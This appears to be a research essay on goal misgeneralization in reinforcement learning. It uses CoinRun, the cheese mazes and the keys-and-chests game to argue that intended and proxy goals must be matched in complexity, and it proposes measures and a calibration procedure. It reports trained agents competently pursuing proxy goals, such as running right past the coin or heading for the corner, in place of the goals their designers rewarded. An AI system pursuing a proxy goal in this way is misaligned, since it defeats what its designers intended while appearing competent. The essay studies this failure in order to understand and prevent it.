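# Matching the Complexity of Intended and Proxy Goals in Reinforcement-Learning Tests of Goal Misgeneralization

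## CoinRun, the cheese mazes and why unequal difficulty limits what they show

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained machine-learning system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. A robot that walks smoothly into the wrong room has failed in this way, unlike one that walks into a wall when the lighting changes because it has lost a skill.

Most experiments on goal misgeneralization use reinforcement learning. A program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for some of what it does. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns each observation into an action, to increase this reward. In these experiments the policy is a neural network. Software usually generates many random levels, such as mazes or runs of platforms and pits, to stop the agent from memorizing a single route.

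The intended goal is the one the designers want and reward. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns the same or nearly the same reward during training. In the two games that made goal misgeneralization well known, the proxy goal seems easier than the intended one, which makes the results hard to interpret.

### From the green arrow to the coin

The experiments began with a proposal in Evan Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019) to train an agent where several simple goals explain the reward equally well, then test it where those goals lead to different behavior. Hubinger also suggested repeating the test with networks of different capacity and different inductive biases, meaning the built-in tendencies of a network and its training method to arrive at one solution rather than another.

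Hubinger soon illustrated this with a maze. The agent trains on small mazes in which a green arrow marks the exit, and is then tested on a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. If it wanders aimlessly, it has failed to generalize at all. If it walks to the exit, it has generalized as intended. If it navigates competently to the arrow, its skill has generalized but the intended goal has not. One early reader could not tell from the larger maze whether Hubinger intended the agent to reach the exit or the arrow, and the training mazes do not distinguish the two goals for the agent either. Hubinger guessed that networks would favor proxies that are easier to pursue and simpler to specify in terms of the input, and wanted to test this in an environment where some proxies had these properties and others did not.

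The experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), first made public in 2021, used modified games from Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated arcade games. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, jumps obstacles and dodges enemies. Its only reward is 10 for touching a coin, which ends the episode (one attempt at a level). During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still ran and jumped well, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

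In the maze game, a mouse looks for cheese. Procgen normally puts the cheese anywhere in the maze, but Langosco and colleagues fixed it in the top-right corner for training and scattered it again for the test. During the test, the mouse still went to the top-right corner. Both results held across several seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run.

This maze reverses the roles in Hubinger's, where the place was the intended goal and the object was the proxy. Here the cheese is the intended goal and the corner is the proxy. The designers choose which goal to call intended, and swapping the labels does not change the relative difficulty of the two goals.

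In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and ten seeds. As a control, they made the coin invisible, and the agent's reward hardly changed. In the moved-coin levels, the agent apparently collected coins only by bumping into them as it moved right. Langosco and colleagues had compared their agent with a hypothetical one that cannot see the coin. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often, so the coin may have weakly attracted it in their version.

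CoinRun's reward was specified correctly, because the agent receives it if and only if it collects the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses this point and still uses CoinRun as its standard example.

### Two definitions, and a condition that matters later

Langosco and colleagues say that a policy misgeneralizes its goal when it earns low reward in the new environment but still acts in a goal-directed way. To define "goal-directed", they compare p_agt(τ), the probability that a mixture of goal-seeking agents would produce the agent's path τ, with p_dev(τ), the probability that a mixture of "devices", fixed rules with no goal, would produce it. The policy counts as goal-directed if p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the paths it takes.

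They tested the definition on hand-made paths in a 20×20 grid. It gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, and about 0.07 to paths that mostly wandered at random. The method therefore separates the two kinds of failure in a small grid, but they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

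Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be *capable* of the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally define this as needing only a little extra tuning to perform the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. If an agent fails this test, its trip to the wrong place counts as a capability failure. The requirement may seem minor for CoinRun, but it determines whether the fixed-corner maze counts as goal misgeneralization at all.

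### Levels that separate the two goals

Whether training can favour one goal over the other depends on the levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the classification that later work needs. Write R for the intended goal's reward, R̃ for the proxy's, and V^R(π; θ) for the total reward, discounted for delay, that policy π can expect in level θ. The level is non-distinguishing if

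$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen constant C ≥ 0.

In a hypothetical maze, a mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. A corridor leads up to a fork, where one branch runs along the top to the top-right corner and the other drops to a dead end at the bottom right. Both ends are 12 steps from the start. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, multiplied by 0.999 for each step of delay after the first.

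- Put the cheese in the top-right corner. The shortest route to the corner is the shortest route to the cheese, and a mouse with either goal earns 0.999^11, about 0.99. The level is non-distinguishing.
- Move the cheese to the dead end. A mouse that walks to the corner and stays there has done perfectly by the proxy and earns nothing, a loss of 0.99. The level is distinguishing.
- Brick up the dead end with the cheese inside. No policy can earn anything now, so going to the corner costs nothing, and the level is non-distinguishing even though cheese and corner are far apart.

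If the cheese is in the corridor before the fork, the mouse runs into it whichever end it is heading for, and the episode stops. An experimenter therefore learns nothing from this level about where the mouse was going. The level still technically counts as distinguishing under the formal definition, because the mouse can no longer reach the corner and so every policy is equally good for the proxy, including those that avoid the cheese.

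Such mazes are common enough to matter. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. They sampled 10,000 random mazes and kept only those with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide. They also dropped mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, which left 5,239. An experimenter who scores every random maze alike will therefore include many in which the network never has to choose between the cheese and the corner, and these will dilute the results from the mazes where it does.

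The share of training levels that are distinguishing, α, was zero in the original CoinRun and fixed-corner experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when α is low, a policy that always pursues the proxy earns close to the best possible average reward in training. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, this policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops at a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, that policy could therefore be the pure proxy policy whenever α ≤ ε. When α = 0, this is possible even with perfect training.

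The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, but it doesn't model how networks learn, so it can't be used to predict which acceptable policy training will find. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" both earn full reward during training, so the reward doesn't determine which one the agent learns.

### Why an agent might walk to the corner

Agents went for the corner rather than the cheese across seeds. If the choice were random at the start of training, some would have gone for the cheese, so the network, the training algorithm or the game systematically favours the corner. At least four explanations fit this result.

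*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), the experimenters' early write-up, suggested that "go right" wins in CoinRun because it is simple in terms of actions, and said the same of going to the corner in the maze. In a comment below the post, the reader adamShimi objected that finding a corner is a good deal more complex than always moving right. The objection seems correct, because a mouse heading for the corner still has to solve the maze and may have to go left or down to get there. Both goals require finding a route, but to reach the cheese the mouse must also locate it in the image. The complexity gap, the difference between the two goals on some stated measure, is therefore probably wide in CoinRun and narrower in the maze. AdamShimi also wondered whether a narrow gap would take fewer corrective examples to overcome. Nobody could say, because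 the experiments did not measure the gap in either game.

In their published paper, Langosco and colleagues give a broader set of reasons to expect proxies to be easier to learn. Proxies may use simpler features, use features that the network's inductive biases favour, or yield reward more often than the intended goal does. The last reason cannot apply to the coin and the corner, because they yield reward at the same moment in training.

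An agent can end up pursuing one goal instead of another because it learned that goal first. In CoinRun, the agent first learned to run to the right-hand end of the level. Once it does this reliably, it already collects every coin in training, so it has little error left to learn from about coins.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides evidence that timing has its own effect. The study trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, 12 of them on a single target and 96 on one target followed by another. It then offered each agent pairs of objects to see which it reached first. Agents were still attracted to features of the first target after the second stage of training, even when the second target lacked them. When the two targets shared a feature, agents valued the second target's new features much less. Reversing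 the order of such a pair could change the final preferences significantly. Both orders use the same two targets, so the targets' complexity alone cannot explain the change.

The finding does not apply directly to CoinRun because Brown and Young imposed the order of the goals, whereas in CoinRun both goals are available from the first step and the order emerges during training. The agent presumably learns the easier goal first. If so, simplicity and timing favor the same goal in the original games, and rerunning those games will not separate the two effects.

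If the cheese never moves during training, its position carries no information, and nothing rewards the network for learning to locate it. A mouse that ignores the cheese after it has been moved may therefore be unable to detect it.

The evidence here is mixed. Langosco and colleagues trained a family of 15 maze networks, the *n*th with cheese only in the top-right *n*×*n* squares. Mini and colleagues concentrated on the 5×5 network, whose training included some variation in the cheese's position. It reached the cheese in about 71% of the mazes where it faced a real choice, and in many of the others it headed for the top-right region. Halfway through this network, they found 11 of 128 channels (grids of internal activity) that track where the cheese is. When they replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the network's most likely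 move at the decision square changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese in the other maze was in the same place. Since the network detects the cheese's location and uses that information, inability is a poor explanation for how often it fails to go to the cheese.

Mini and colleagues report that neither the 1×1 nor the 2×2 network pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region, and they left both out of their analysis of the mouse's choices. The 1×1 network was trained with the cheese fixed in the corner, as in the famous demonstration. A network that cannot locate the cheese would take the same path as one that locates it but goes to the corner anyway. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, only the second is goal misgeneralization. To tell which applies to the 1×1 or 2×2 network, researchers could briefly retrain it on scattered cheese and see whether it learns the task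 much faster than an untrained one.

**Factors other than simplicity may affect which goal a network learns.** In Brown and Young's experiments, shape generally influenced agents more than colour did, and a cross attracted them more strongly than other shapes. An agent may learn to head for a tall wall rather than a small coin in a busy scene because the wall is more salient, meaning that it stands out more in the image, even if "go to the coin" is a simple rule. The agent may also have learned a different proxy from the one the experimenters had in mind. Langosco and colleagues considered whether their CoinRun agent was heading for the end wall, and needed further tests to favour "move right".

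More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and different ones can apply in different mazes. The 5×5 network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close to the decision square. Straight-line distance helped predict its choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps, although an ideal route-finding agent would use only the number of steps. What the network learned may therefore not be well described as a single goal.

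### An existence proof, and a comparison it cannot support

The original result still holds. One agent is enough to show that goal misgeneralization occurs, if it had a correct reward, kept its skills and competently pursued a different goal. The CoinRun agent meets these conditions, whatever the reason it goes right. The fixed-corner mouse also counts under Langosco and colleagues' definition, and it counts under the stricter definition if it could quickly learn to fetch the cheese.

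The experiments show that ordinary training repeatedly produces agents that pursue the wrong goal, even in games designed to encourage good generalization. The theorem about α establishes only that the wrong goal is available. The experiments therefore help answer the objection that the result is trivial because two goals that agree on every training level give no reason to expect the agent to pick the intended one. Hubinger raised this worry in the original proposal and half accepted it.

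Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display the failure, so the examples provide little evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere. They also acknowledge that their account does not predict which goal training will produce, and they list the effect of scale as an open question.

Scale is where unequal difficulty does the most damage. Suppose, as an invented example, that a small network goes to the corner in 90% of distinguishing test mazes and a large one in 50%. It is tempting to conclude that larger networks have less of a taste for simple goals. A crude model shows why that does not follow. Let p be the share of distinguishing mazes in which a network of size N pursues the proxy, and write

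$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_N + k\,\Delta_N.$$

Here Δ_N is the complexity gap for that network (positive when the intended goal is harder), k is the gap's weight, and b_N is the remaining preference. The left-hand side is about 2.2 for the small network and 0 for the large one. This could be because b_N is zero for both and the gap has closed, since spotting cheese is trivial for the large network, or because the gap is the same for both and b_N is 2.2 lower for the large network. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it gives only one number per network, and the equation has two unknowns even if k is known and constant.

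More test mazes would not help, since they would only measure p more precisely. The difference in difficulty has to be removed. If the two goals are shown to be equally hard for the small network and, separately, for the large one, then Δ_N is zero for both and p gives b_N directly. Salience and accidents of timing could still contribute to b_N and would need separate controls, but timing would no longer systematically favour the proxy.

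The task is therefore to build an environment in which the intended goal and the proxy goal are equally difficult to learn and to compute, train agents on levels where both goals lead to the same behavior, and then see which goal the agents pursue on levels where the goals lead to different behavior.

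## Defining and measuring the complexity of each goal

Two goals can be equally difficult by one measure and differ greatly by another. For example, a corner and a piece of cheese might take equally long to walk to, while the cheese is much harder to find in the image. Anyone who claims that two goals match therefore has to specify the measure. Five measures are serious candidates, and all of them depend on distinguishing goals from policies.

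### Goals and the policies that achieve them

A goal defines which outcomes count as success, while a policy chooses the actions. "Go to the top-right corner" is a short goal, but a policy that achieves it in any maze has to find a route through each one.

The two kinds of complexity can even give opposite rankings. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define their corner goal as a reward for the first visit to the corner, so a full definition needs an extra marker recording whether the mouse has already been there. The cheese goal needs no such marker, so the corner goal is slightly more complex to define, even though a policy has to detect less to pursue it.

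Training changes only the policy, so the policy's complexity is the kind that can affect what training finds. A workable definition takes the simplest policy that achieves the goal:

$$C(g)=\min_{\pi\,:\,S_g(\pi)\,\ge\, s} C(\pi)$$

Here S_g(π) is the share of levels in which policy π achieves goal g, s is a chosen standard such as 90%, and C(π) is the policy's complexity on the measure the experimenter picked. The complexity gap is C(intended) − C(proxy).

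The result depends on which levels S_g includes. If the cheese is always in the corner, the simplest way to reach it is to go to the corner, so the gap is zero by definition. The gap is informative only if the cheese's position varies across levels.

### Description length and the share of parameter settings

A policy's description length is the number of bits in the shortest complete specification of it. For a neural network, the geometric version of this idea is the fraction of parameter space that implements the policy. If a policy fixes *k* bits of the network's parameters and leaves the rest free, that fraction is 2^(−k), so fixing ten more bits makes it about a thousand times smaller.

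*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 post based on a summer school discussion, argues that training favours simple goals because they fix fewer parameters. In a space of three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface and fixing two leaves only a line, and a search is more likely to run into the surface. The post applies this argument to a game in which an agent gathers apples, as well as shields against monsters. The agent keeps gathering shields after the monsters have gone. Both "collect shields and apples" and "collect shields while there are monsters, and collect apples" work in the short training episodes, but the first rule is shorter.

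The argument assumes that simple goals have simple policies and that complex goals have only complex ones. The second assumption is plausible, but the first fails for chess, where a few lines are enough to define checkmate but not to specify a strong policy.

The premise about parameter space has some support. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), Valle-Pérez and colleagues showed that the map from a network's parameters to the function it computes is biased towards functions of low complexity. Their result concerns functions in general, and nobody has repeated it for policies that pursue one goal rather than another.

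Nobody can count the parameter settings directly. The post proposes nudging a trained network at random, retraining it briefly, and repeating this a few hundred times to estimate how many dimensions the solutions fill. It also proposes scrambling random parts of the network to see how easily the behaviour breaks. Neither test had been run for the post, which calls the scrambling test very indirect. In a maze, scrambling would mostly damage the route-finding that both goals share, so an experimenter would have to count only the cases in which the mouse still navigates well but heads for the wrong place.

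The length of a goal's written description is also a poor guide to the length of its representation inside a network. "Cheese" is one word in English, but a network has to learn to detect it from pixels.

Which policy an agent learns depends on the amount of training data as well as description length, so even a correct description length would not be enough to predict it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest total message, which consists of the description of the model plus whatever the model fails to predict. A more complex model wins only once there is enough data for its better fit to save more bits than its longer description adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cheese policy takes 600 bits more to describe than the corner policy, and that the corner policy's mistakes add an average of 0.05 bits per training level.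 The corner policy gives the shorter total until training has covered 600 / 0.05 = 12,000 levels. If α is zero, the corner policy makes no mistakes, so its total remains shorter however much data there is.

### Information about the target

The second measure is the number of bits about the target's position that the policy must read from the observation. An experimenter can calculate it from the program that generates the levels, before training anything. If the target appears in square *i* with probability p_i, its position carries

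$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

bits, which is largest when all the squares are equally likely.

- A target that is always in the same corner carries 0 bits.
- A target somewhere in a 5×5 region carries at most log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits.
- A target anywhere in a 13×13 maze carries at most log₂ 169, or about 7.4 bits.

Each doubling of the region's side adds 2 bits, and walls reduce the figure slightly. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' 13×13 mazes, each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. This leaves about 126 places for the cheese and lowers the figure to about 7.0 bits for a network that has already processed the wall positions.

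The policy can locate the corner without extra information only if the maze has a fixed size. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a fixed size, which they list as a difference from Langosco and colleagues' maze. If mazes come in eight equally likely sizes, the policy needs another 3 bits to locate the corner.

These figures are upper bounds on the information the policy needs. At a fork with two branches, it needs only one bit to identify the correct branch, although it usually has to locate the cheese to get that bit.

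The bigger weakness is that counting bits doesn't measure how hard they are to extract from the agent's input. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents receive the cheese's position as a separate grid with one square switched on, while Langosco and colleagues' agents have to find the cheese in a colour picture. The position can carry the same 7 bits in both cases, but reading it from the grid takes almost no computation, while reading it from the picture requires a learned detector.

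### Computation and network size

The count of bits leaves out how much computation a goal requires. One measure of this computation is the size of the smallest network of a given design that can achieve the goal. An experimenter can estimate this size by training networks of increasing size on one goal at a time and noting the smallest that reaches the required standard of performance.

Route-finding will account for most of this number for both the corner and the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculate the best possible score in a maze with the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest route between every pair of squares. One run gives the routes to both the corner and the cheese, and the cheese goal adds only the step of looking up where the target is. Two networks that each need hundreds of units for route-finding could therefore have almost the same minimum size, even if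 only one needs a detector.

Network size can be informative when there is no large shared task. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained small classifiers to label words from the internal activity of a language model, using a method that removes unneeded units during training. The two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for real parts of speech, but only to 214 and 137 for labels assigned to words at random. The classifier was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.5%), so judged by accuracy alone, the random labels would have seemed easier.

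The smallest network that *learns* a goal may be much larger than the smallest that could carry it out. The minimum size also depends on the network's design. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, applies the same detector everywhere in the picture, so it can find an object in an unfamiliar place with far fewer parameters than a fully connected network would need.

### Training steps in a calibration run

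A more direct approach is to train the agent on each goal separately and count the environment steps it needs to reach a fixed success rate on new levels. In each calibration run, only one of the two goals earns reward, and pursuing the other cannot help the agent earn it.

This covers everything that makes a goal hard for the network and training algorithm that the experiment will use, including detection, route-finding and unanticipated quirks of the design. It also covers factors unrelated to complexity.

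The distance to a goal affects how soon an agent starts learning to reach it. In an empty 13×13 grid, a mouse that starts in a random square is about 12 steps from the corner on average, but fewer than 9 from a randomly placed piece of cheese. An untrained mouse will stumble on the cheese sooner and start learning earlier. A calibration run that doesn't correct for distance would therefore make the cheese look easier to learn than it is.

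Goals also differ in reward density, which is how often the agent encounters the event that counts toward the goal. The standard example is the keys-and-chests maze, which Langosco and colleagues also tested. The agent collects keys, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. They trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys and tested it with twice as many keys as chests. During testing, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

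Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because this proxy is less sparse than opening chests. At any point in an episode, the agent has collected at least as many keys as it has opened chests, and it always collects its first key before receiving its first reward. The agent receives no reward for collecting keys, so their density must affect learning indirectly. The training algorithm includes a critic, which predicts future reward. Once the critic has learned that holding a key predicts reward, picking one up raises its prediction, and training reinforces the actions that led to the key.

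Keys are not necessarily easier to see than chests, and finding a route to either is the same kind of problem. Density could therefore make the proxy easier to learn without making it simpler. The example does not fully separate density from complexity, though, because a good chest policy must also check whether the agent is holding a key, which adds some complexity.

To prevent differences in reward density from affecting a calibration run, the experimenter can reward each goal only once per episode, end the episode when the agent reaches the goal, and check that an agent acting at random reaches the two goals about equally often.

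### Extractability of the target

Extractability is how easily a given network learns to extract a feature, which the count of bits doesn't measure. Voita and Titov's method measures it by minimum description length. One person has a set of inputs and their labels, and another has only the inputs. The first must send the labels to the second in as few bits as possible. The easier the labels are to learn from the inputs, the shorter the message can be.

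Their "online" version works in blocks. The sender transmits the first block of labels with no model at all. Both people then train the same classifier on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end. The total length is

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

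where K is the number of possible labels, t_i is the number of examples sent after block *i*, S is the number of blocks, and p_θi is the classifier trained on those t_i examples. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on up to 100%.

For a maze, the inputs would be 100,000 images of levels, and the label would be the target's square, one of 169. Without learning, the message takes about 740,000 bits. The first block of 100 images always takes about 740 bits. If the target is a fixed corner, the total should stay near that minimum, because the classifier soon gives the same answer every time. If the target is the cheese, the total depends on how quickly the network learns to find it.

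Message length is a more reliable measure than accuracy. Real parts of speech took 173 kilobits to encode and the random labels took 302, although accuracy was higher for the random labels. Changing the seed also changed the rankings by accuracy but not those by message length.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, asked whether extractability predicts which of two features a network uses. The target feature determines the correct answer, and the spurious feature usually accompanies it. They divided the spurious feature's message length by the target's, so a higher ratio means the target is relatively easier to extract. They also varied the share of training examples that had the spurious feature without the target, much as α varies the share of distinguishing levels.

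The simplest test used sequences of ten numbers as inputs and the presence of the number 2 as the spurious feature. When the target was the presence of the number 1, both features were very easy to read, and counterexamples in 0.1% of the data were enough for the network to use the target alone. When the target was that the first and last numbers were equal, the target's message was about a thousand times longer than the spurious feature's, and the network failed even when a large share of the data contradicted the spurious feature.

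They then tested language models on 20 pairs of grammatical features. The easier the target was relative to the spurious feature, the less contrary evidence the models needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. The ratio usually predicted this better than the message length of either feature alone, which is a good reason to measure the complexity of both goals. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature.

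The message for the feature "the first and last numbers are equal" was 398 kilobits long, although sending the 200,000 labels with no learning would have taken only 200 kilobits. Lovering and colleagues attribute the excess to classifiers that overfitted the small early blocks. A message this long shows that a feature is hard to learn but does not measure how hard it is.

The pattern also appears in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue film reviews positively when the prompt contained a target feature and negatively when it did not. When the training data did not distinguish the target from a spurious feature, the model relied on the target more in tasks where the target was relatively easy to extract. In harder tasks,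 the model stopped following the spurious feature only when contrary examples made up 1%, 5% or even 50% of the training data. Cruz and colleagues excluded runs that had not produced a good policy. Their tasks also involved no navigation, so the study supports extractability as a predictor of which cue a policy uses but provides little evidence about how long a whole goal takes to learn.

Most of this work probed pretrained language models, but an agent in a maze usually starts from an untrained network. Lovering and colleagues' experiments with number sequences are the better precedent, because their network also started from scratch. For the same reason, the probe in a maze should be an untrained copy of the agent's own network.

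The measurement must also use levels in which the cheese moves independently of the corner. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured how available a misleading label was to a network and found that measured availability rose as the label became more strongly correlated with the true one. In an image dataset with several misleading cues, the same measure missed a cue that the network learned later. A probe for the corner and the cheese can likewise miss a proxy that the experimenter did not think to measure.

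### Predictivity and availability

A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right answer, and its availability is how easily a network can extract and use it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the two separately, using synthetic data with two hidden features. They set each feature's predictivity as the probability that its sign matched the correct label. They controlled its availability by changing the strength of its signal in the input or by passing it through layers of random transformation.

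When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the one with the stronger signal. If that signal was strong enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks showed more of this bias, and purely linear ones showed little. In an image version, the colours of a circle and a square each indicated the answer, and an image-recognition network relied more on the colour of whichever shape covered more pixels.

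In the original CoinRun and the fixed-corner maze, the two goals already predict reward equally well. Adding levels that distinguish them makes the proxy less predictive without making the cheese any easier to find. This gives the agent a reason to prefer the intended goal, which helps prevent misgeneralization but doesn't produce a matched environment.

### The coin and the cheese on these measures

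In CoinRun, "move right" needs almost no target detection. The agent has to see pits and enemies for either goal, but the coin goal also needs a coin detector, the bits to encode the coin's position, and some way of steering towards it. The coin goal is therefore much more complex on every measure that separates target detection from the skills both goals share.

The complexity comparison assumes that the proxy is "move right". Langosco and colleagues tested a version in which the agent could walk through the end wall. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic, however, predicted the most reward just before the wall, which suggests the proxy "reach the wall". That proxy would require the network to recognize a wall, so it is more complex than the policy's. The complexity gap between the intended goal and the proxy therefore depends on whether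 the experimenter measures the policy's proxy or the critic's.

In the maze, both goals need route-finding, so the cheese goal adds at most 7.4 bits of complexity for a 13×13 grid, plus the complexity of recognizing the cheese in the image. The recognition part could be close to zero when the cheese has its own input grid.

In a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post, adamShimi linked a narrow gap to fewer corrective examples, but noted that CoinRun seemed to be an exception. Its gap looked large, yet moving the coin in just 2% of training levels cut the failures to about a third. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' later corner-maze experiment, the gap should be narrower, yet ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. The narrower gap therefore appeared to need more correction, but the two experiments used different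 games, observations and amounts of training, and neither measured its gap, so the comparison can't establish how the gap affects the number of corrective examples needed.

### How to calibrate two goals

No published study appears to have calibrated an intended goal and a proxy goal by training an agent on each of them separately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they never used their corner or dish proxies as the training reward. Brown and Young trained a separate agent on each of 12 objects, for 3 million steps each, but used these agents to study preferences.

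1. **Fix everything that the goals share.** Use the same network, training algorithm, maze generator, observation format, episode length and size of reward for both.
2. **Make two single-goal versions.** In one, only the cheese earns reward. In the other, only the corner does. Scatter the cheese in both, so that neither target gives away the other and the images look alike. Reaching the unrewarded target does nothing.
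3. **Equalize the chances of stumbling on success.** Drop mazes in which the mouse cannot reach the target, and choose starting squares so that the shortest routes have the same spread of lengths in both versions. Then compare the success rates of an agent that acts at random.
4. **Choose the standard in advance.** For example, require 90% success on new levels, and call the goals matched if one takes no more than 1.25 times as long as the other.
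5. **Train several seeds on each goal** and record when each run reaches the standard. Count runs that never reach it as failures instead of dropping them.
6. **Compare the ratio of average training times, with its uncertainty.** The whole 95% interval should lie between 0.8 and 1.25. A merely "insignificant" difference is not enough, because two seeds per goal would produce one almost regardless of the truth.
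7. **If the goals do not match, change the environment and calibrate both again with new seeds.** A change to the cheese also changes what the corner agent sees.

In this example with invented numbers, the experimenter trains five seeds on each goal, finds that the cheese takes about twice as long to learn, and makes the cheese larger in the image. Averages are geometric means, which suit ratios.

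| Version | Cheese only (millions of steps) | Corner only (millions of steps) | Ratio of averages | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cheese | 6.0, 7.5, 6.6, 8.1, 7.0 | 3.1, 3.6, 2.9, 3.8, 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.5 |
| Large cheese | 3.4, 3.9, 3.2, 3.8, 3.6 | 3.3, 3.0, 3.9, 3.5, 3.2 | 1.06 | 0.93 to 1.21 |

The version with large cheese passes. It passes for this network and this training algorithm, and a larger network would need its own calibration.

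### When the measures disagree

Measures of complexity will often disagree. Suppose a second object replaces the corner as the proxy goal and appears in several input channels, while the cheese appears in only one. The positions of the object and the cheese carry the same number of bits, but the object's position is probably easier to extract.

Most experiments should match goals by training steps, because they study what training produces and this measure uses the same training. The probe is most useful for finding out why two goals differ. If the targets are equally extractable but one goal takes twice as long to learn, the cause is probably distance, density or some other feature of the task. If training times match but extractability doesn't, two differences may be cancelling out, for example if one target is harder to see but closer. It is better to remove both differences, since they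 may stop cancelling out when the network or the mazes change.

Experiments that test the effect of one complexity measure are an exception to matching the goals on every measure. To test whether networks prefer goals with short descriptions, for example, an experimenter has to vary description length while holding training times equal. Matching description length as well would remove the effect under study.

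### The objection that order matters more

A comment on *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests thinking about "kinetics rather than energetics". In chemistry, the product that forms fastest is not always the most stable one. Similarly, a network may keep whichever goal it learned first, as perhaps happened in CoinRun. If so, the order in which the network learned the goals would matter much more than the share of parameter space each goal fills.

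There is good evidence that networks learn patterns in a regular order. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training dynamics, reviews work in which networks learned differences in averages first, then how pairs of features vary together, and only later more intricate patterns. Language models similarly begin by predicting words according to how common they are. *Position* also warns that networks might learn simple patterns first because those patterns are frequent in the data, rather than because they are simple.

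An agent does not always keep the goal it learns first. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* describes a game in which an agent earns reward for chopping down trees, and trees grow back faster when more are standing. The agent starts by chopping every tree it can, and later learns to chop only when more than six remain. In that game, the simpler behaviour kept reducing the agent's reward. When α is zero, pursuing the proxy goal carries no penalty, so an agent that learns the proxy first might never abandon it. Brown and Young's finding that an established value can hold back a new one also suggests this.

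The objection is strong against description length and bit counts, which ignore learning time, but weaker against calibration runs, which measure it directly. If both goals take equally long to learn, neither has a built-in head start at the 90% mark.

Two agents can reach 90% success at the same time but progress at different rates before then. Suppose the corner and cheese agents both reach 90% after 3.5 million steps, but the corner agent reaches 50% after 1 million and the cheese agent only after 3 million. In joint training, the corner goal would still have a long lead. An experimenter should compare the times to 25%, 50% and 90% success, and give the first two at least as much weight as the last.

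Separate runs also cannot show how two goals interfere when a network learns both at once. In a given seed, a small random lead for one goal might grow until it determines which goal the network pursues. If the goals are well matched, these leads should favour the corner in some seeds and the cheese in others, so the final experiment needs enough seeds to distinguish a consistent preference from chance.

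## Randomizing the position of the coin or the cheese

The most common adjustment to CoinRun and the cheese maze is to vary the reward's position. If the coin sometimes lies in the middle of the level, an agent that only runs right will miss some coins and lose reward. Three research groups have run sweeps, which are series of training runs that differ in one setting, to see how much randomization an agent needs to learn the intended goal. More randomization generally led agents to pursue the intended goal more often, but it did not make the intended and proxy goals equally complex.

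### Moving a few coins

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was in a random reachable place instead of at the right-hand end of the level. They measured capability failures (the agent dying or getting stuck) on levels like those in training, and goal misgeneralization on levels with randomly placed coins.

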